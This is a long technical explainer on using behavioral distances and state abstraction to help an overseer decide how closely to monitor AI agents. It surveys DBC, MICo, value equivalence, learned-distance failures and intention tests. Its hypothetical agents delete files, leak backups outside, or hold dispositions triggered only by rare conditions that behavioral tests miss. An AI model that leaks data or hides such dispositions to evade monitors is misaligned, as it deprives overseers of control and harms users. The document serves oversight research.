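Grouping states by their best action is also useful when the "actions" are the overseer's own choices of oversight level. Two states then share a group exactly when they need the same level. According to *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022), grouping by best action gives the smallest process that still contains the optimal policy, but building it requires solving the original problem first. The overseer would likewise need to know the right levels before forming the groups.

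### Equal harm at different times

The expected harm is 0 from A, 1 from B and 0.9 from C, so the value distance is 1 between A and B, 0.9 between A and C, and only 0.1 between B and C. Under on-policy bisimulation, B and C are 1.9 apart. With a tolerance of 0.2 on the value distance, an overseer would group B with C and leave A on its own. Without discounting, B and C would have the same value, and no tolerance could separate them.

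However, the harm comes immediately in B and one step later in C, so the time to intervene differs. The table shows the expected harm under four responses, assuming the agent otherwise carries on as planned.

| The overseer... | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| blocks nothing | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| blocks only the deletion | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| blocks only the next action | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| ends the session before the deletion | 0 | 0 | 0 |

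A reviewer who checks only the deletion can save the files in B but has no reason to object in C, where the leak happens in the next action. Checking only the next action would stop that leak, but in B the files would already be gone. Giving both states the same level of oversight therefore means reviewing both steps, which requires an unnecessary approval each time.

Two states can have equal values even when the timing of their harms differs more. An agent that leaks a little data at every step, with a harm of 0.1 each time, causes a total discounted harm of $0.1/(1-0.9) = 1$ if it never stops. That equals the value of B, where one action does all the damage. There is plenty of time to notice the slow leak and limit the damage, but no time to do so in B.

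Value equivalence can also hide the difference between task phases. At the ALFWorld cabinet, with a discount factor of 0.9, an agent carrying the mug has a task value of 1, and one that still has to fetch it has a value of 0.9 if fetching takes one extra step. These values are close, although the agent should act differently in each phase. If the value measures harm instead, the difference is zero unless one phase is more dangerous.

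One remedy is to compare whole columns of the table instead of just the top row. B and C differ by up to 1 under the same response, so this comparison separates them clearly. It returns to comparing the values of actions rather than the values of states, with the overseer's responses as the actions. However, the overseer now has to estimate what would happen under interventions that may never appear in the logs.

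### When the total is enough

The last row of the table shows where the simple criterion works. If the only choice is whether to end the session, B and C are nearly the same, because stopping prevents a harm of 1 in one and 0.9 in the other. The same is true when deciding whether to run a job or which finished sessions a reviewer should read first. Only the total expected harm matters for these decisions, so separating B from C would divide the data without any benefit.

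Values are also the easiest of the three criteria to estimate. For 1,000 recorded states, an overseer needs 1,000 averages of the harm that followed, whereas a full table of distances has 499,500 pairs. The overseer also doesn't have to solve a transport problem or decide how far apart two actions are. Logs from an older version of the agent may help with the estimates. *Forward and Backward State Abstractions for Off-policy Evaluation* (2024) explains that two policies can take different paths through the full state space and still look similar in a smaller one, which makes it easier to estimate one policy's value from another's data.

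With a discount factor of 0.9, total harm ranges from 0 to 10. Dividing that range into intervals of 0.5 gives 20 groups, however many histories there are, and any two states in a group differ in total harm by at most 0.5. This limit prevents chains of neighbors from joining distant states into one group, as can happen under other distances.

Value equivalence is always at least as coarse as on-policy bisimulation with the same signal, because the bisimulation distance is an upper bound on the difference in value. It is usually also coarser than policy similarity, since many different courses of action do the same amount of harm. A and B are an exception, because the agent acts identically in both but their values differ. Even a crude value estimate is therefore more useful than a perfect comparison of actions to an overseer who mainly worries about missing backups.

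### How well learned models keep the values

When the logs hold too little data to average directly, the overseer needs a learned model. MuZero is the best-studied example of a model built to predict values. Jinke He and colleagues trained 30 MuZero agents on each of two control tasks, balancing a pole and landing a spacecraft, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. They compared the rewards each model predicted for a sequence of actions with the rewards the real environment gave.

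The models' predictions for the agent's own policy were almost perfect over one or a few steps. The errors grew with the number of steps, even within the 5 to 10 steps covered in training, so the models weren't fully value equivalent even for the policy that had produced their data. Their predictions were worse for actions the agent rarely took. In the two control tasks, models from early in training were also very inaccurate for policies that the same agent learned later.

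He et al. also had the agents plan without the learned policy that normally guides MuZero's search. This partly worked for the pole-balancing task and failed completely in the other two environments. The policy evidently helps by keeping the search among familiar actions, where the model is more accurate. But an overseer most needs predictions about unusual behavior and untried interventions.

Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, confirmed the drift in two board games and three Atari games, and found one reason MuZero still plays well. In Go, some predicted values were too high and others too low, so averaging over many predicted positions cancelled much of the error. In Pong, the errors were mostly in one direction, and averaging didn't help. Very large searches made play worse in Breakout and Ms. Pacman. In the board game Gomoku, the model's values stayed accurate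 for about ten moves after the game had ended, even though the board positions it predicted were impossible. Value equivalence is meant to work this way, but an overseer couldn't use such a model to learn how the harm would happen.

A 2025 analysis found a flaw in the training loss itself. Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, show that losses like MuZero's are biased when the model makes random predictions. Let $\hat V$ be the value of the state that the model predicts and $V$ the value of the state that really follows. If the two are sampled independently, the average squared error is

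$$E\big[(\hat V - V)^2\big] = \big(E[\hat V] - E[V]\big)^2 + \text{Var}(\hat V) + \text{Var}(V)$$

The middle term penalizes a model for being uncertain, even when the uncertainty is correct. Suppose a command leads to a harm of 1 in 10% of cases and to no harm otherwise. A perfect model has an error of $0 + 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18$. A model that always predicts no harm has an error of $0.01 + 0 + 0.09 = 0.10$, so training would favor this less accurate model. Voelcker and colleagues correct this by sampling the model at least twice and subtracting its own variance, which lowers the perfect model's error to 0.09.

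Using the same loss to learn the values causes a second problem, which this correction doesn't fully solve. If a command sometimes leaves a backup and sometimes doesn't, the loss pulls the two resulting states' values together, even when the model of the environment is perfect. Both values may then be wrong even if their average is right, which is how false merges arise. Voelcker and colleagues recommend learning the values separately, using a standard method that compares each state with its own successor.

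Their corrected loss gave the most accurate values in small random environments, except in nearly deterministic ones. It also clearly improved MuZero-style training on simulated humanoid robots, but made less difference for simulated dogs. Most MuZero-style programs use deterministic models, which avoid the bias, but Voelcker and colleagues point out that a model built on a language model would naturally be random.

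Using a wider variety of value functions seems to help. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) recovers the world model implied by an agent's action values, and finds that this model improves with the number of goals the agent has learned, as well as with network size and performance. This fits the theory, in which every added function rules out some wrong models. It is another reason to use a separate signal for each kind of harm, which puts B and C at least 0.9 apart.

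Training can also target states that look alike. Yue, Kang and colleagues (2022), in *Value-Consistent Representation Learning for Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, observe that two similar images may lead to very different returns, and train predicted states to match real ones in the values of all available actions. They still needed a second loss that compares the states themselves, because early value estimates are too poor to learn from. *Learning Counterfactual World Models for Embodied Reasoning under Partial Observability* (2026) also trains on pairs of states that look the same but need to be kept distinct, and on pairs whose values differ. Removing parts of the method one at a time showed that the improvement came from these pairs. An overseer could similarly collect "confirm deletion" screens with and without a backup and train on the difference.

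## Estimating distances from an agent's data

An agent has too many possible histories to tabulate the distance between every pair, so researchers train an *encoder*, a network that turns each recorded state into an embedding (a vector of numbers). They train it so that the distance between two embeddings approximates the behavioral distance between the two states. The encoder can then compute embeddings for histories that have never occurred before.

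The true distances are unknown, so the network can't be trained on them. Like the exact calculation, these methods improve each estimate using the current estimates of other distances. The training target for a pair of states is the difference in their immediate rewards plus the discounted distance that the network currently assigns between the states that follow.

### Deep Bisimulation for Control

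Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, introduced a widely used method of this kind, Deep Bisimulation for Control (DBC). It trains an agent and its encoder together by repeating five steps:

1. The agent encodes the current state, acts, and stores the state, action, reward and next state.
2. The program draws a batch of stored steps and shuffles a copy of it, which gives each step a random partner.
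3. It updates the policy.
4. It updates the encoder so that the distance between partners moves toward the target.
5. It updates a dynamics model, which predicts the next embedding from the current embedding and the action.

For two partners with embeddings $z_i$ and $z_j$ and rewards $r_i$ and $r_j$, the encoder reduces the squared error

$$\Big(\|z_i - z_j\|_1 - |r_i - r_j| - \gamma\, W_2(\hat P_i, \hat P_j)\Big)^2$$

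The first term adds up the absolute differences between the two vectors. $\hat P_i$ and $\hat P_j$ are the predicted distributions of the next embeddings, and $W_2$ is a variant of the Wasserstein distance. The program holds the predictions fixed during this update, so the encoder can't reduce the error by changing the target.

In states A and C from the deletion example, with harm as the reward, the deletion is harmless, so the reward term is 0. Suppose the model predicts next embeddings that are 1 apart, because in A the agent then stops, while in C it sends the backup copy outside. With a discount factor of 0.9, the target distance is 0.9. If the current embeddings are only 0.2 apart, the squared error is 0.49, and the update pushes them apart.

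DBC avoids the transport problem by assuming that predictions are Gaussian, which gives $W_2$ a simple formula. In one dimension, with means $\mu$ and standard deviations $\sigma$, it is

$$W_2 = \sqrt{(\mu_i-\mu_j)^2 + (\sigma_i-\sigma_j)^2}$$

But a Gaussian has a single peak, and a software command often has two distinct outcomes. Suppose a backup command leads to an embedding of 0 when it succeeds and 10 when it fails, and fails one time in ten. The best-fitting Gaussian has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 3. The model would make the same prediction for a command whose results spread evenly around 1 with that standard deviation.

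Zhang and colleagues also treat a few consecutive camera images as the complete state. That is reasonable for a simulated robot, because a few frames show its position and speed. It is not reasonable for an agent that checked for a backup fifty steps ago, because its last few observations would not include that check.

### MICo and independent sampling

Castro, Kastner and colleagues (2021), in *MICo*, drop both the Gaussian assumption and the search for the best transport plan. Their distance, short for "matching under independent couplings", draws one next state for each side independently and averages over the draws:

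$$U(x,y) = |r^{\pi}_x - r^{\pi}_y| + \gamma\, E\big[U(x',y')\big]$$

Here $x'$ and $y'$ are the states that follow $x$ and $y$ under the policy. Recorded steps are enough to estimate this. Given one step from $x$ to $x'$ with reward $r$ and another from $y$ to $y'$ with reward $\tilde r$, the estimate moves a small fraction $\alpha$ of the way toward the new target:

$$U(x,y) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,U(x,y) + \alpha\big(|r-\tilde r| + \gamma\,U(x',y')\big)$$

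One can treat the pair $(x,y)$ as a single state in a larger decision process whose reward is $|r^{\pi}_x-r^{\pi}_y|$. $U$ is then the value of the pair, so standard methods for learning values apply. Castro and colleagues use this to prove that the estimates converge to $U$ if every pair keeps coming up, the fractions shrink at a suitable rate, and rewards depend only on the state.

Harm signals usually break the last condition, because harm depends on what the agent does. If the agent deletes a file on half its visits to some state, two recorded visits to that state will differ in harm half the time, even though the expected harm is the same for both. Castro and colleagues recommend comparing state-action pairs in such cases.

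$U$ keeps the value guarantee, so the expected discounted harms of two states differ by at most $U(x,y)$. But it is not a pseudometric, because independent draws can put a state at a positive distance from itself. Bertran and colleagues corrected the same effect. Suppose a backup command succeeds 90% of the time and the complete and broken outcomes are 1 apart. Two independent draws disagree with probability $2 \times 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.18$, so the state is at least $0.9 \times 0.18 \approx 0.16$ from itself. The Wasserstein distance would be zero, because the best transport plan matches each outcome with itself. An overseer who merges only states within 0.1 of each other would therefore put two identical copies of this state in separate groups. These false splits most affect the states with the least certain outcomes.

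The network that learns $U$ stores this self-distance separately. It approximates $U$ as

$$U(x,y) \approx \frac{\|\phi(x)\|^2 + \|\phi(y)\|^2}{2} + \beta\,\theta(x,y)$$

where $\phi(x)$ is the embedding of $x$, $\theta$ is the angle between the two embeddings, and $\beta$ is 0.1 in the main experiments. For a state and itself the angle is zero, so the squared length of the vector is the self-distance. The angle represents what is left of $U(x,y)$ after subtracting half of each state's self-distance.

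Grouping by this *reduced* distance removes the false splits but loses the guarantee. Castro and colleagues show this with two states. State $x$ gives a reward of 1 and then stays put or moves to $y$ with equal probability, while $y$ gives zero reward forever. With a discount factor of 0.9, the values differ by about 1.82 and $U(x,y)$ is also 1.82. The distance from $x$ to itself is 1.06, which makes the reduced distance only 1.29, less than the difference in value. In randomly generated decision processes, the reduced distance was larger than the difference in value on average, but an overseer needs to worry about the cases where it is smaller.

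### Wrong distances with a low training error

Several known failures can't be detected from the training error. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong (2021), in *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning*, analyze what happens when nearly all rewards are the same. If every recorded reward is zero, as in harm logs with no incidents, the encoder can map all states to a single point, which they call *collapse*. Every distance and every target is then zero, so the error is zero too.

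They also calculate how close to collapse the correct solution already is. If transitions are deterministic, the average on-policy distance between two random states is

$$\text{average distance} = \frac{\text{average difference in reward}}{1-\gamma}$$

Suppose one step in a thousand causes a harm of 1 and the rest cause none. The average difference in harm between two random steps is then about 0.002. With a discount factor of 0.9, the average distance is about 0.02, out of a maximum of 10. Small errors in the network can easily hide differences of that size.

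The opposite failure is *explosion*, which is easier to see. If the dynamics model predicts embeddings slightly farther apart than any real ones, each update raises the targets for the next, and the embedding vectors keep growing. No true distance can exceed the range of the rewards divided by $1-\gamma$, so Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong use this bound to cap the length of the vectors. DBC diverged on a pole-balancing task where they shrank the rewarded range of angles to 1% of its usual size, and adding only the cap made it work.

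They counter collapse by adding an *intrinsic reward* for reaching states that the model predicts badly, and by training the encoder so that a second network can infer the agent's action from two consecutive embeddings. In a task where a car must climb a hill and rewards are rare, every method without the intrinsic reward scored close to zero. DBC with the intrinsic reward but without the cap also failed.

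These remedies help an agent learn, but they don't fully suit an overseer. An intrinsic reward separates states by how surprising they are, which may have little to do with harm. Predicting the action preserves information about what the agent did, but "confirm deletion" is the same action whether or not a backup exists, so the encoder can still discard that difference. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong warn that removing details unrelated to the task could lead to unsafe decisions in unfamiliar situations.

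*Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* (2026) replaces the reward difference with a difference between predicted rewards and proves that the distance then can't collapse, assuming the predictions contain some random error. But random error alone wouldn't separate the states that need different oversight. Placing hazards in a test environment would probably help an overseer more, because the logs would then contain real differences in harm.

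Stale data cause a different error. On-policy bisimulation and MICo describe one policy, but *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2025) points out that the training programs draw their rewards from stored experience, much of it from earlier versions of the policy. Suppose the previous version of an agent always stopped after the deletion in state C, while the new version always sends the copy outside. If 90% of the logs come from the previous version, the average harm of the next action is estimated as 0.1 instead of 1, and the distance between A and C as 0.09 instead of 0.9. These estimates fit the mixed data, so one has to recompute the distances from recent logs alone to notice the error.

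Fixed logs can also be missing steps. *Understanding and Addressing the Pitfalls of Bisimulation-based Representations in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zang, Li and colleagues, 2023) examines why bisimulation methods do worse when the agent can't collect new data. With full coverage, the true error in the distances is at most the average training error divided by $1-\gamma$, but when steps are missing, the distances can be wrong by any amount even if the training error is zero.

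In one example, two states have zero reward and should be at distance zero. The logs record where each state leads but not what happens after that. With a discount factor of 0.9, a network can assign the two states a distance of 0.9 and their successors a distance of 1. These distances satisfy the equation exactly, and no recorded step contradicts them.

The same gap can produce a false merge. If the logs of A and C end right after the deletion, an encoder can set both the distance between the two states and the distance between their successors to zero, and the equation again holds. Sessions that crashed, timed out or stopped when someone intervened leave these gaps, and such sessions are probably not a random sample.

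Zang and colleagues change the training objective to expectile regression, a form of least squares that penalizes errors in one direction more than in the other, so that training relies less on pairs outside the data. They also rescale rewards for methods that measure distance by angle, because that distance has a fixed maximum that the targets may exceed. Both changes improved agents on two sets of benchmark tasks, but neither gives an overseer information about what happened after a log broke off.

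### What the metric loss adds

An agent with a learned metric may do well for reasons other than the metric, because these methods usually add other training objectives. The most important is *self-prediction*, which trains the encoder so that the current embedding and action predict the next embedding. Luo and colleagues compared five methods that differ in several ways like this.

| Method | How it compares next states | Other predictions it trains | Limit on vector length |
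|---|---|---|---|
| DBC | Gaussian formula | reward, next embedding | none |
| DBC-normed | Gaussian formula | reward, next embedding | maximum length |
| MICo | random samples | none | none |
| RAP | Gaussian formula | reward, next embedding | none |
| SimSR | random samples | next embedding | fixed length |

DBC-normed uses Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong's cap but not their other additions. The two baselines without a metric were SAC, a standard learning algorithm, and DeepMDP, which adds reward prediction and self-prediction to SAC.

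The study covered 34 simulated control tasks: 20 in which the agent received numbers, such as joint angles, and 14 in which it received images. Luo and colleagues added irrelevant numbers or changed the image backgrounds, which gave 370 combinations of task and distraction. All of them satisfy the block assumption, so the full observation always reveals the true state.

SimSR did best on most numerical tasks and RAP on most image tasks, while DBC did worst overall. SAC and DeepMDP were surprisingly strong. Luo and colleagues then added layer normalization, a standard operation that rescales a network's activations, to the encoders for six of the numerical tasks. DeepMDP's average score across the six works out to 364 out of 1,000 without it and 790 with it. SimSR averaged 776. Removing self-prediction from SimSR made it perform much worse.

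Scores measure how well the agent performs, so Luo and colleagues also tested the embeddings directly. For each state the agent visits, they create variants with the same relevant facts but different distractions, and they draw other visited states at random. Let Pos be the average embedding distance from a state to its variants, and Neg the average distance to the random states. The *denoising factor* is

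$$\text{DF} = \frac{\text{Neg} - \text{Pos}}{\text{Neg} + \text{Pos}}$$

The factor runs from −1 to 1, and higher values mean the encoder ignores distractions better. If variants are 0.2 apart on average and random states are 1 apart, the factor is 0.67.

Experiments isolated the metric by training separate encoders on the metric loss alone, while an ordinary SAC agent collected the data. These encoders filtered out some of the distraction, but less than encoders trained on self-prediction alone. Adding a metric loss to self-prediction generally did not improve results further. An overseer who wants to ignore irrelevant detail should therefore try self-prediction with normalization first. The evidence comes from simulated robots and a single learning algorithm, so language agents might behave differently, but anyone who favors the metric now needs to show that it improves on self-prediction.

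The denoising factor detects false splits well but false merges poorly, because it compares each state with random others. Two random states usually differ in many ways, so an encoder can separate them without representing the one fact that matters. Suppose an encoder maps all variants of a state to the same vector. Pos is then 0, and the factor is Neg divided by Neg, which is 1. The encoder could merge every deletion screen, with or without a backup, and still get a perfect score, as long as it didn't merge everything else too. The study therefore doesn't show whether a metric loss would help to separate look-alikes.

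### Clustering a language model's activations

A language model computes vectors for its input, so one can measure distances between these activations without a separate encoder. *BiPACE* does this during training to decide which of an agent's steps to compare with each other. It takes the activations at the last token of the prompt, from the eighth layer from the end in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, and compares them by cosine distance. Each step joins the nearest existing cluster if the distance to its center is at most 0.10, and otherwise starts a new one. The prompt lists recent observations and actions, so the activations may reflect some history as well as the current screen.

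*BiPACE* documents how the settings were chosen for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. The researchers ran the model on 240 practice sessions from six families of household tasks and trained a probe on each of several layers to identify the task family. They wanted a layer with high accuracy, at least five clusters and a moderate share of single-member clusters. The last layer they tried was the most accurate, at 81.2%, but formed only four clusters, so they chose a middle layer with 81% accuracy and twelve clusters. They then set the radius so that a typical cluster had four to eight members.

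The method clusters only attempts at the same task, so the task family never varies within a comparison. The task phase does vary, and the selection rule doesn't test for it, which is a weakness for oversight. An overseer could use the same procedure with a probe for the phase.

Early in training on ALFWorld, the simulated household, 34.2% of groups had only one member when steps had to match on the exact observation, compared with 17.3% when steps were grouped by clustering activations. Success rose from 90.8% to 97.1%, but the clusters account for only part of this gain. The method also compares the results of different actions within each cluster, and *BiPACE* tested the parts separately.

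| How steps are grouped | Compares actions within a group? | Success |
|---|---|---|
| exact observation | no | 90.8% |
| activations | no | 93.0% |
| similar wording | yes | 95.4% |
| activations | yes | 97.1% |

The wording-based control represents each step by its short character sequences, or n-grams, and uses no information about the policy. It came within 1.7 percentage points of the activation-based method. With three training runs per method and spreads of about one point, activations are probably better than wording, but most of the gain doesn't depend on them. HGPO, which groups steps by matching histories, also reached 95.4%.

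*BiPACE* proves that the error from grouping stays small if the states in each cluster are close under the MICo distance. Each cluster's states are close in activation space, but nobody measured whether they are also close under MICo. Their activations might instead be similar because they share a topic or phrasing.

Near the end of training, 58.3% of the clusters with several members contained more than one action. This could happen whether or not the clusters mix different situations, because the agent samples its actions from a distribution and can act differently in identical states. If it takes its most likely action 90% of the time, eight visits to exactly the same state will include at least two different actions with a probability of about $1 - 0.9^8$, or 57%. Testing whether the clusters mix situations would require comparing the action probabilities after each history rather than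 the sampled actions.

### Measuring disagreement between runs

Abichandani and colleagues, whose formal picture of an agent appeared at the start, adapt MICo to language agents in another way. Their distance, Recursive Semantic Divergence, needs no reward. A language model judges whether two actions amount to the same thing and assigns a disagreement $\delta$ of 0 if they are equivalent, 1 if they contradict each other, and 0.5 if the case is unclear. The distance between states $s$ and $t$ is

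$$U(s,t) = E\big[\delta(a_s, a_t)\big] + \gamma\, E\big[U(s',t')\big]$$

where the agent draws the actions $a_s$ and $a_t$ independently, and $s'$ and $t'$ are the states that follow. It resembles policy similarity, with a judge in place of the comparison of probabilities and independent draws in place of the transport plan.

What was a nuisance in MICo is the main result here. The distance from a state to itself is the expected discounted disagreement between two independent runs that start there:

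$$U(s,s) = E\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k\, \delta(a_k, a'_k)\right]$$

A score of zero means the agent always does the same thing in substance, even if the wording varies. A score of 0.1 means two next actions contradict each other at most 10% of the time, and at least 80% of the agent's choices fall into one class of equivalent actions. Both guarantees assume a reliable judge. Once trained, the network estimates the score from the history in one pass, without new runs.

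Abichandani and colleagues then trained agents to lower their own score and measured how much their progress varied across repeated attempts. The table shows the change in the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean). ToolSandbox contains general tool-use tasks, and τ²-bench simulates airline customer service.

| Model | ToolSandbox | τ²-bench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | −50.5% | −30.9% |
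| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | −26.8% | +14.2% |
| Qwen3.5, 4 billion | −10.8% | −20.0% |
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion | −2.6% | −10.8% |

The coefficient of variation fell in seven of eight cases, and average progress rose in all eight. But a higher average lowers the coefficient even if the spread stays the same. On τ²-bench, the smallest model's average score rose by 37%, which alone would cut the coefficient by about 27%. The Qwen2.5 results are also based on eight test tasks per benchmark, with eight attempts at each. When the judge scored the 7-billion-parameter model's runs directly, disagreement fell from 0.672 to 0.317 on ToolSandbox but barely changed on τ²-bench (0.873 and 0.875).

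In the one case where variation rose, the agent had begun failing more regularly on one task, and its average progress on that task fell from 0.375 to 0.125. A consistent agent can still behave badly. In the deletion example, an agent that always sends the backup copy outside from state C has a self-distance of zero there. A high self-distance is more informative because it identifies steps where past runs are a poor guide to the next one, and an overseer could review more of those steps.

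Using the same network to compare two different states is riskier. It was trained only on pairs from the same task at the same step number, so distances between different tasks or between an early and a late step are extrapolations. The network also compares runs position by position. If one run books a hotel and then a flight, and another books the flight first, the judge marks both steps as contradictions, although both runs end with the same bookings. With the discount factor of 0.8 that Abichandani and colleagues used, the difference in order alone adds 1.8 to the distance.

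The judge did well on tool calls, rating 97.6% of pairs with the same tool and arguments as equivalent and 93.9% of pairs with the same tool but different arguments as contradictory. Four other large language models agreed with it 95% to 98% of the time, but a small open-source model agreed only 41.6% of the time, so the choice of judge matters. The judge also rated every sampled pair of calls to different tools as contradictory, which would separate two harmless ways to list a folder. Like policy similarity, it can't distinguish A from B at the deletion, because it is given the action but not its effect.

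### Checks before relying on a learned distance

The distances can be wrong even when the training error is low, so an overseer has to test them in other ways. Most of the failures above leave signs that the overseer can look for.

| Check | Warning sign | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|
| measure the average difference in harm between recorded steps | it is close to zero | too little signal, risk of collapse |
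| train the encoder several times from different random starts | the same pair gets very different distances | missing steps in the logs |
| recompute distances from recent logs only | states get different nearest neighbors | stale data |
| change file names, dates or wording in a history | the distance to the original is large | false splits |
| restore two states in a test environment and run the agent from each many times | average harm differs by more than the distance | false merges |

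The last check is whether the distance satisfies the value guarantee, as a correct bisimulation or MICo distance for harm must. This check takes many runs when harm is rare, so it makes sense to use them on pairs that the encoder places close together.

Random pairs are little help in finding false merges. The overseer needs a test set of paired histories that end in nearly the same observation but are known to need different oversight. Changing one earlier fact can create such a pair. For example, a tool prints "backup found" ten steps before the deletion screen in one version of a session and "no backup found" in the other. In another pair, an invoice agent asks to send a file with the same name to the same auditor, but in one version it has copied raw rows into the file. The change must appear in the record, or no encoder could detect it, and someone should confirm that the outcomes differ.

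The simplest result to report is the share of look-alike pairs that fall within the merging tolerance. As with reviewed steps, if none of 149 independent pairs merge, one can be 95% sure that the rate is below 2% for pairs of that kind. One can also compute the denoising factor with look-alikes in place of the random states. An encoder with a Pos of 0.1 and a Neg of 1 scores 0.82 in the original version, but it scores −1 in the new version if it maps each look-alike pair to a single point.

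Some of the look-alikes should involve facts that were not used in training or in choosing the tolerance. An encoder trained on hundreds of missing backups may have learned to detect the word "backup", so a test on file permissions or recipients shows more about how it treats unfamiliar differences. Running the same test on a wording-based distance and a self-prediction encoder also shows whether the more complicated metric is worth using.

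If the encoder keeps wrongly merging one type of pair, tracking the missing fact explicitly, as a task automaton does, may work better than more training. The overseer can label each state with that fact and never merge states with different labels. The learned distance then only has to group states that share a label.

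## Looking for different intentions behind the same behavior

A test set of look-alike states works when someone knows which pairs need different oversight, but usually nobody knows this when the difference is in the agent's intentions. An agent may take the same actions in two states for different reasons, and those reasons can matter when circumstances change. To test for such differences, an overseer needs to define intention in terms of things one can observe or change.

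### Intention as a response to a guaranteed outcome

In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) define intention by imagining that the outcome is guaranteed. An agent intends to cause an outcome with its action if some other action would be just as good for the agent, provided that the other action were also guaranteed to cause the outcome. In their example, Alice waters her plants to make them grow, and she would no longer want to water them if they were certain to grow anyway.

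Known side effects don't count as intended. For example, suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He knew this would happen, but he didn't intend it, because he would still want to start the fire if the car were sure to burn anyway. An overseer should still care about the car. Similarly, in state B from the deletion example, the agent may delete the only copy of the files without intending to lose them, and the loss is just as bad. Looking for intentions therefore supplements the comparison of harms but can't replace it.

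In symbols, let $U$ be the agent's total utility, $\pi$ its policy and $\hat\pi$ some alternative policy. The agent intends a set of outcomes $Y$ if, for some alternative,

$$E_{\pi}[U] \le E_{\hat\pi}[U_Y]$$

where $U_Y$ is the utility when the outcomes in $Y$ turn out as they would have under $\pi$, whatever the agent does. No smaller set of outcomes may satisfy the inequality, which keeps side effects out.

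Suppose an agent deletes an old file that takes up disk space and happens to contain a customer's complaint. The agent values the free space at 5, and deleting the file takes effort it values at 1, so deleting is worth $5-1=4$ and keeping the file is worth 0. If the space were guaranteed to be freed anyway, keeping the file would be worth 5 and the agent would keep it, so it intended to free the space. If only the loss of the complaint were guaranteed, keeping the file would still be worth 0 and the agent would still delete it, so losing the complaint was a side effect. A second agent that values losing the complaint at 5 and the space at 0 would delete the same file to get rid of the complaint.

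An overseer rarely knows an agent's utilities, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioral test for intention, in which the overseer fixes an outcome and checks whether the agent changes its policy.

| What the tester fixes | Agent that wants space | Agent that wants the complaint gone |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | deletes | deletes |
| the disk has plenty of space | keeps the file | deletes |
| the file no longer contains the complaint | deletes | keeps the file |

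The two versions agree if the agent's policy is optimal under every such intervention and the agent switches policy only when it strictly gains by switching. Real agents meet these conditions only roughly. For example, an agent that deletes old files out of habit keeps deleting them even when the disk is nearly empty.

Ward and colleagues apply the test to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the coin normally lies at the right end of the level. One agent had trained only on such levels, and another on levels with coins in many places. On a normal level, both agents get the coin by running to the right. When experimenters put a coin directly in front of the first agent, it still ran to the end of the level, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behavior. The second agent changed course, so getting the coin was one of its intentions.

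The method gave mixed results on GPT-4. When a user reported a possible heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, the model told the user to call for help and not to self-treat. Once the user added that an ambulance was on its way, the model recommended the aspirin. This fits an intention to get the user emergency help. In another case, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended the user to learn this. More likely, the extra sentence made the model notice what it was translating. An intervention has to guarantee the outcome without giving the agent another reason to change its behavior, so adding a disk is a better test than telling the agent that there is enough space.

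Agents can also have several reasons at once. If an agent wants both to free the space and to get rid of the complaint, and either reason would be enough, it still deletes the file when the tester fixes only one of those outcomes, so the tester has to fix both. With ten possible outcomes there are 1,023 combinations, and Ward and colleagues accept that checking them all is infeasible in practice.

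### State D and the rare event

Ward and colleagues' full definition allows an agent to intend an outcome in some circumstances but not in others. This matters for oversight when the circumstances are rare. Suppose state D is like state A in that a backup exists, and the agent confirms the deletion and then normally stops. The upload service is usually offline, but with probability 0.01 it comes back just after the deletion. If it does, the agent in D sends the backup copy outside, while the agent in A still stops.

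With a discount factor of 0.9, the distance between A and D is

$$0.9 \times 0.01 \times 1 = 0.009$$

On-policy bisimulation with harm, policy similarity and the difference in expected harm all give this number. Almost any practical tolerance would put A and D in one group. If a tester can switch the upload service on, however, the agent sends the copy every time, and the distance is 0.9, as it is between A and C. One can write this as a largest difference over the set $X$ of inputs that the tester can choose:

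$$d_{\max}(s,t) = \max_{x \in X}\, d(s,t \mid x)$$

Waiting for the event to happen by itself is slow, as the table shows.

| How the event comes about | Distance from A to D | Chance of at least one event in 100 runs | Runs for a 95% chance of one event |
|---|---|---|---|
| by itself, probability 0.01 | 0.009 | 63% | 299 |
| by itself, probability 0.001 | 0.0009 | 9.5% | 2,995 |
| the tester sets it | 0.9 | 100% | 1 |

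The expected distance is the right one for predicting how much harm will happen if conditions stay as they are. But the probability of 0.01 comes from the upload service. A technician who repairs the service or an attacker who can switch it on raises that probability to nearly 1. This raises the expected distance from 0.009 to about 0.9, even though the agent hasn't changed.

The largest difference has the opposite weakness, because two states with different histories will nearly always respond differently to some input, if only by giving a different file name when someone asks for it. Measuring the difference in harm instead of in actions removes such trivial cases. Limiting $X$ to inputs that could plausibly occur removes more false splits, but someone then has to judge which inputs are plausible.

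Finding the event is harder than setting it. In the table, the tester already suspects the upload service. If the agent sends the copy only under one combination of 20 yes-or-no conditions, the tester has about a million combinations to try.

### What behavior can't reveal

Even exhaustive behavioral testing misses some differences between states. Two states are indistinguishable if every sequence of inputs produces the same actions from both, or the same probabilities of actions if the policy is random, so no behavioral test can separate them.

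Even distinguishable states can be hard to identify. *Inexhaustible uncertainty* describes a theorem that Edward Moore, a pioneer of automata theory, proved in 1956. In some machines, a test exists to tell apart each pair of states, yet no single experiment is sure to reveal which state the machine started in, because testing changes the state. Suppose an agent has one of three dispositions: to send a file when the upload service returns, to send it when a manager asks for it, or never to send it. Suppose it also drops its plan after any test that doesn't trigger it. If the tester restores the upload service first, an agent that was waiting for the manager's request drops its plan and then behaves exactly like the harmless one. Starting with the manager's request hides the first disposition in the same way.

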